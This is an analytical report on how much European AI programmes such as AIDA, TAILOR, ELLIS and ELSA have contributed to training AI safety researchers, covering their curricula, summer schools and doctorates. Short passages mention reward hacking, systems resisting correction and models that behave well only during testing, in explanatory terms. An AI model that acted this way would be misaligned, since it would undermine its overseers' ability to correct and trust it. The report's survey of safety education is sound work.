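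AISHA's partners plan courses on generative AI, training for teachers, apprenticeships, and scholarships that include help for people returning to work. They also want a common European standard for AI qualifications. They intend to teach students, professionals, small companies and public administrations, according to INESC-ID, a Portuguese research institute in the project. A PhD student might take one of the courses, but AISHA's published plans don't include funding for doctorates.

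### Where AIDA, ELLIS and CAIRNE fit in

| Programme | What it pays for | Known role of AIDA, ELLIS or CAIRNE |
|---|---|---|
| Apply AI Strategy | Mostly wider use of AI in industry; PhDs through the Science for AI pilot | None as organisations, though CAIRNE and ELLIS are founders of Adra, which gave advice on the strategy |
| RAISE: Science for AI pilot | Research, including PhDs and postdocs | Unknown, because the winner has not been named |
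| RAISE doctoral networks | PhDs that combine AI with another science | Unknown; applications have only just closed |
| Ordinary MSCA doctoral networks | PhDs in any field | No known role as organisations; their member universities can apply |
| AISHA | Short courses, apprenticeships and workforce training | None known |

ELLIS is in the best position to gain from the new research money. Its members already run ELIAS, which has 35 partners and €11.0 million, and an institution must belong to an ELLIS unit to join the ELIAS research centre, according to ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *ELIAS*. Many ELLIS sites could probably also meet the Science for AI pilot's requirements for a legal structure, dedicated facilities and a large number of AI research teams.

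AIDA has no laboratories and may have no legal personality, so it probably could not join that pilot as a research partner, though its member universities could. The winning group must also work with existing networks and AI associations, so it could list its doctoral courses through AIDA or recruit through CAIRNE. Both would be easy to arrange, but no such plans have been announced.

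## How much have these programmes contributed to training AI safety researchers?

AIDA, TAILOR and ELLIS have probably added only a modest number of AI safety researchers, mostly through ELLIS doctorates rather than shared courses. None of the three set out to train safety researchers, but each could have helped by teaching safety, supporting doctorates on safety topics, or training people who later moved into safety work. There is decent evidence about the teaching, very little about the doctorates, and almost none about later careers.

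### Safety in AIDA's courses

Pitas and colleagues listed 38 courses in AIDA's first curriculum in February 2021. They had no syllabus yet for 13 of them, so any count depends partly on titles. Five courses clearly dealt with some part of trustworthy AI:

- **Adversarial Learning and Explainable AI** (University of Florence) covered how attackers fool a model with altered inputs or corrupt the data it learns from, some defences, and ways to interpret a model.
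- **Explainability and Interpretability in Machine Learning** had no syllabus, though two researchers at a Swiss university planned to teach it.
- **Advanced Deep Learning** (Université Côte d'Azur) included reducing bias and explaining neural networks, among other topics.
- **AI Ethics and Regulation** (KU Leuven) covered the requirements of trustworthy AI, including safety and security, and technology with both civilian and military uses.
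- **IP/IT Law and Emerging Technologies** (KU Leuven) covered liability, privacy and intellectual property, for AI but also for nanotechnology and biotechnology.

None of the five was mainly about safety in the narrower sense, which covers problems such as systems that pursue the wrong goals or resist correction. The curriculum had three courses on games and only one on attacks against AI systems. That balance suits a media project, but a student who followed the curriculum closely would have learned far more about images and video than about how AI systems fail.

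AIDA's published totals don't break registrations down by subject. If the later catalogue had the same mix as the 2021 list, and all courses were equally popular, about 460 of the 3,500 registrations would have been for the five kinds of course above, including about 90 for courses on attacks. The true numbers could be quite different, but they are unlikely to be large.

More recent examples don't suggest a big change. In October 2025 AIDA advertised a one-day NVIDIA course on the fundamentals of deep learning (Efi P, 2025, *Join the new AIDA online short course*). Aristotle University of Thessaloniki's *Invited Lectures, Tutorials, Short Courses, Workshops* lists trustworthy AI and explainable AI among the topics of AIDA's 2025 summer school, alongside generative AI and large language models. AI4AGRI also mentions law, ethics and responsible AI among the subjects of AIDA's seasonal schools.

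The August 2026 summer school in Debrecen is the best current example because its preliminary schedule is public. The University of Debrecen planned ten one-hour plenary talks, three full-day NVIDIA workshops and three half-day workshops on workplace skills. Two of the talks were about failures, with Mohamed Chetouani of Sorbonne University due to speak on detecting robots' mistakes and My T. Thai of the University of Florida on rare failures in autonomous driving.

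Two of the NVIDIA workshops, totalling 12 hours, were about building AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. By comparison, the schedule had two hours on failures of any kind and three on digital marketing. No title on the schedule mentioned alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people intend.

| Subject | AIDA's first curriculum, 2021 (38 courses) | Debrecen summer school, 2026 (10 talks and 6 workshops) |
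|---|---|---|
| Robustness and failures | 1 course, on attacks | 2 talks |
| Explainability | 3 courses, including the one on attacks | None by title |
| Ethics and law | 2 courses | None by title |
| Alignment or loss of control | None by title or syllabus | None by title |

The school may have covered somewhat more safety than the titles suggest. The workshops could have included safeguards for agents, and the schedule didn't give titles for the research papers on the last two days. But the University of Debrecen's later account of the event doesn't mention alignment either.

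The way AIDA chooses courses helps to explain the gap. Lecturers propose whatever they want to teach and a committee evaluates the proposals, so the catalogue mostly reflects the interests of people who already know AIDA. Pitas said in Debrecen that a university could assemble an AI programme from AIDA's courses. If the catalogue still has as little on safety as it did in 2021, a university that relied on it would have to find its safety teaching elsewhere.

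### What TAILOR taught about safety

TAILOR had a stronger reason to teach safety, because the EU's definition of trustworthy AI includes robustness. But in the PhD curriculum that Sokol and Flach sketched, safety was one of five interdisciplinary themes, alongside subjects such as philosophy and fairness, rather than one of the seven main tracks. They put verification (checking that a system meets its specification) under "miscellaneous". A student could probably have earned many badges in machine learning without studying safety or verification.

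TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* gave safety more space. Törneholm (2022) reports in *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* that Fredrik Heintz, who coordinated TAILOR, wanted the roadmap to show funders and policymakers how many research problems remained. Its safety section recommends that researchers verify systems where they can, and measure how often, how badly and in what conditions systems fail. It also criticises the habit of testing AI only on standard benchmarks. A model can score well on a benchmark and still fail when an attacker alters its input or conditions change.

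All of this is useful to a safety researcher, but the section doesn't discuss misaligned goals or loss of human control. The closest it comes is suggesting that academics could anticipate risks that companies miss, particularly from general-purpose systems such as language models. The roadmap has a separate section on the trustworthiness of these models, which had become much more prominent since TAILOR was planned.

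TAILOR intended to publish a second and final version. But in December 2024, after TAILOR had ended, AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still described the document as the first version, so the public text seems to predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

TAILOR covered alignment directly in its handbook, an online encyclopedia for students, researchers and non-experts. One of the handbook's seven chapters, *Safety and Robustness*, has nine key terms, including alignment, adversarial attacks, evaluation and negative side effects, which are harms that a system causes while pursuing its main goal. The chapter also mentions reward hacking, which happens when a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted.

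The handbook's definition of safety covers how a system stops operating and what happens when it does. This is relevant to loss of control because people need to be able to shut a system down safely. But the chapter's introduction mentions existential risks only once, as a possible concern about more capable future systems, and none of the nine key terms is about deception or power-seeking.

The entry on alignment is short but good. In TAILOR's *Alignment*, José Hernández-Orallo and three co-authors separate the question of what people want from the question of how to build it into a system. Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, they give six possible answers to the first question:

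- what a person instructs the system to do
- what the person intends
- what the person's behaviour shows they prefer
- what they would want if they were rational and informed
- what is objectively in their interest
- what is morally right

Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors argue that none of these fully captures what alignment should be. They add that the technical question would be hard even if everyone agreed on the goal. It is difficult to specify what a system should do, and much harder to specify everything it shouldn't do, because people leave most of that to common sense. In their example, a robot asked to make a dinner with protein in it puts the cat in the oven. They concluded that progress on alignment was "not keeping up with the developments of AI as a field".

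A student could learn from the handbook what the alignment problem is and where to read more, but not how to do research on it, because that takes experiments and supervision. It's unclear how many students have used the handbook.

### Safety doctorates in the ELLIS programme

ELLIS has the best chance of producing safety researchers because it offers years of supervised research, but it leaves the choice of topic to students and their advisors. According to ELLIS's *About the Program*, students focus mainly on fundamental research in machine learning and related fields, and safety is only one of the subjects they might pick.

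Zhijing Jin is the clearest example of an ELLIS graduate in AI safety. By July 2025 she had accepted an assistant professorship at the University of Toronto, where she planned to lead students working on AI safety and AI for science, according to ELLIS's *Beyond the Thesis with Zhijing Jin* (2025). Her doctorate combined language models with causal inference, the study of how to work out what causes what. Her main advisor, Bernhard Schölkopf, worked on causality in Tübingen, and her second, Mrinmaya Sachan, guided the language side of her research from Zurich.

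Several of Jin's later papers are about safety. One examines how fine-tuning (training an existing model further on more specific data) can accidentally make the model easier to attack. Another tests whether language models can identify one another, which could matter when several models work together. She has also simulated societies of AI agents to study how they behave.

Jin said that she couldn't have developed her research agenda if ELLIS hadn't connected her with both advisors. This is some evidence that ELLIS made a difference, and it is more direct than the evidence for AIDA or TAILOR. But she said it in an interview that ELLIS published about its own programme. She was also working in a very strong laboratory, so she might well have become a safety researcher without ELLIS. She has since become an ELLIS advisor and could interest more students in AI safety.

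A doctorate on a safety-related topic doesn't always lead to a career in safety. Steffen Schneider worked on model robustness during his ELLIS PhD, but his group in Munich now develops machine learning for the life sciences, according to ELLIS's *Beyond the Thesis with Steffen Schneider* (2025). Counting everyone who wrote a thesis on robustness as a new safety researcher would therefore be misleading.

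It's unclear how many of the roughly 500 ELLIS students work on safety. Robustness, interpretability and evaluation are common topics in machine learning, so probably at least one in ten students, or about 50 people, work on them. The number working mainly on misaligned goals or loss of control is probably much smaller. These are guesses, and a count of thesis topics could easily change them.

### ELSA's research on secure and safe AI

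ELLIS members also do safety research outside the PhD programme. The most relevant example is the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU-funded research network that builds on ELLIS. ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023) sets out three challenges: making AI robust and safe, letting organisations train models together without exposing private data, and keeping AI under human oversight.

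ELSA's approach borrows from cybersecurity. Its researchers want to define the threats to a system precisely before claiming it is robust or private. They also look for mathematical guarantees and plan to test their methods in areas such as self-driving cars, health and robotics. A student who learned to work this way would be well prepared to study attacks on AI systems.

ELSA's agenda covers less of the risk from AI systems with goals of their own. Its work on oversight includes interpretability, adapting to changes in data, and the rule of law. Alignment and loss of control don't appear in any of the headings under its three challenges, though it includes a case study on large language models.

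Some doctoral students probably work on ELSA projects, and some of them may also be in the ELLIS programme. But ELSA is a research network set up to work on safety, so its agenda is poor evidence of what ELLIS students usually study.

### Where graduates go

AIDA, TAILOR and ELLIS do not appear to have published surveys of what their former students do. For AIDA and TAILOR, such a survey would also be hard to interpret, because a 16-hour course might have had no influence on a student who joined a safety institute five years later.

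ELLIS is in a better position to find out, because it knows its students and their advisors. So far it has published *Beyond the Thesis*, a series of interviews with graduates. The interviews show how individual careers developed, but they can't show what share of graduates went into safety, because ELLIS chose whom to feature. ELLIS also reports that about 30 late-stage PhD students and postdocs attended a career workshop in Tübingen in October 2026.

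Jin and Schneider both stayed in academic research, so their careers don't show how many ELLIS graduates have joined government safety institutes or the safety teams of AI companies, which employ many of the people who test the most capable models. A short survey of graduates' thesis topics, current employers and share of time spent on safety would answer most of the question. It should also cover whether they would have gone into safety without ELLIS.

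### Is training in trustworthy AI also training in AI safety?

How much these programmes have contributed depends heavily on what counts as safety. One view is that robustness, verification and explainability are all safety skills, so the programmes have contributed broadly. RWTH Aachen, a TAILOR partner, includes all three in its *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026*, for up to 20 master's and senior bachelor's students. If these subjects count as safety, so do AIDA's courses on attacks and explainability, most of TAILOR's safety material and perhaps dozens of ELLIS doctorates.

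There is a lot to this view, but each skill has limits when the worry is a highly capable system with the wrong goals.

Training in robustness probably transfers best to AI safety research. A student who knows how to fool an image classifier can learn fairly quickly to test whether users can get around a chatbot's safeguards. But research on attacks assumes an attacker, and a misaligned system could cause harm even when everyone is using it normally.

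Explainability is more mixed. TAILOR's roadmap describes two ways to explain an opaque model after training: build a simpler model that imitates it, or explain one decision at a time. These methods could help a rejected loan applicant, but they would not reliably expose a model that behaves well only during testing. The simpler model, for example, would imitate the good behaviour. Studying a model's internal workings is more promising for that purpose, but a course on interpretability may not teach it.

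A different problem with verification is that someone has to write the specification. A proof that a system meets its specification is valuable, but it doesn't protect against harms the specification left out. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors made much the same point about alignment when they wrote that people can't easily list everything a system should not do.

The opposing view is that training in trustworthy AI mostly leaves out the risks from highly capable systems. AIDA's courses fit this description well, as does a course on trustworthy AI at the 2025 edition of the European summer school that TAILOR had joined in earlier years. According to KInIT's *ESSAI 2025*, the course approached the subject through EU law and ethics, focusing on the AI Act and the Commission's 2019 guidelines. Students need to know the law, but such a course prepares them more for compliance work than for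 alignment research.

TAILOR's handbook is the best evidence against this view, since it covers alignment and reward hacking in plain terms. It would also be unfair to expect AIDA's 2021 curriculum to anticipate how capable language models would become. The 2026 summer school is harder to excuse, because its organisers chose to spend two full days on building agents.

On balance, the second view describes the courses better, while the first is more convincing for doctoral research. Someone who has spent four years on robustness or interpretability could probably move into AI safety within months, but a student who has taken one short course on explainability is not much closer to the field than any other machine-learning student.

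### What students would have learned anyway

Much of the relevant teaching would have existed without AIDA or TAILOR. AIDA's first courses came largely from AI4Media partners that agreed to open their teaching to outsiders, and in 2025 Efi P still invited lecturers to offer new or existing courses. AIDA's main contribution was therefore wider access. Sokol and Flach found that Oxford already taught doctoral modules on verification and on the safety and governance of autonomous systems, and that Aachen had one on verifying systems that involve chance.

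Universities can also bring in outside lecturers themselves. In spring 2026 the University of Trento, another TAILOR partner, offered its doctoral students a course on AI ethics by a lecturer from Pace University in New York and one on AI for security by a lecturer from Amsterdam, according to the University of Trento's *Courses*. Students there had less need of AIDA for these subjects. It's unknown how many of AIDA's registrants came from departments without such courses.

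In October 2025 Oxford ran a five-day AI safety course on the alignment problem, methods for aligning and evaluating advanced models, interpretability and monitoring, and the social side of alignment. Fazl Barez taught it, with guest lecturers including Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, according to the University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment*. Oxford was a TAILOR partner, but there is no sign that TAILOR was involved in the course.

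The Oxford course had 12 hours of lectures, within the 5 to 16 hours AIDA allows for a short course, and covered far more alignment than AIDA's entire 2021 curriculum. A course this short cannot replace a doctorate in AI safety, which would add several years of supervised research. But AIDA could offer a similar course next semester if one qualified lecturer proposed it.
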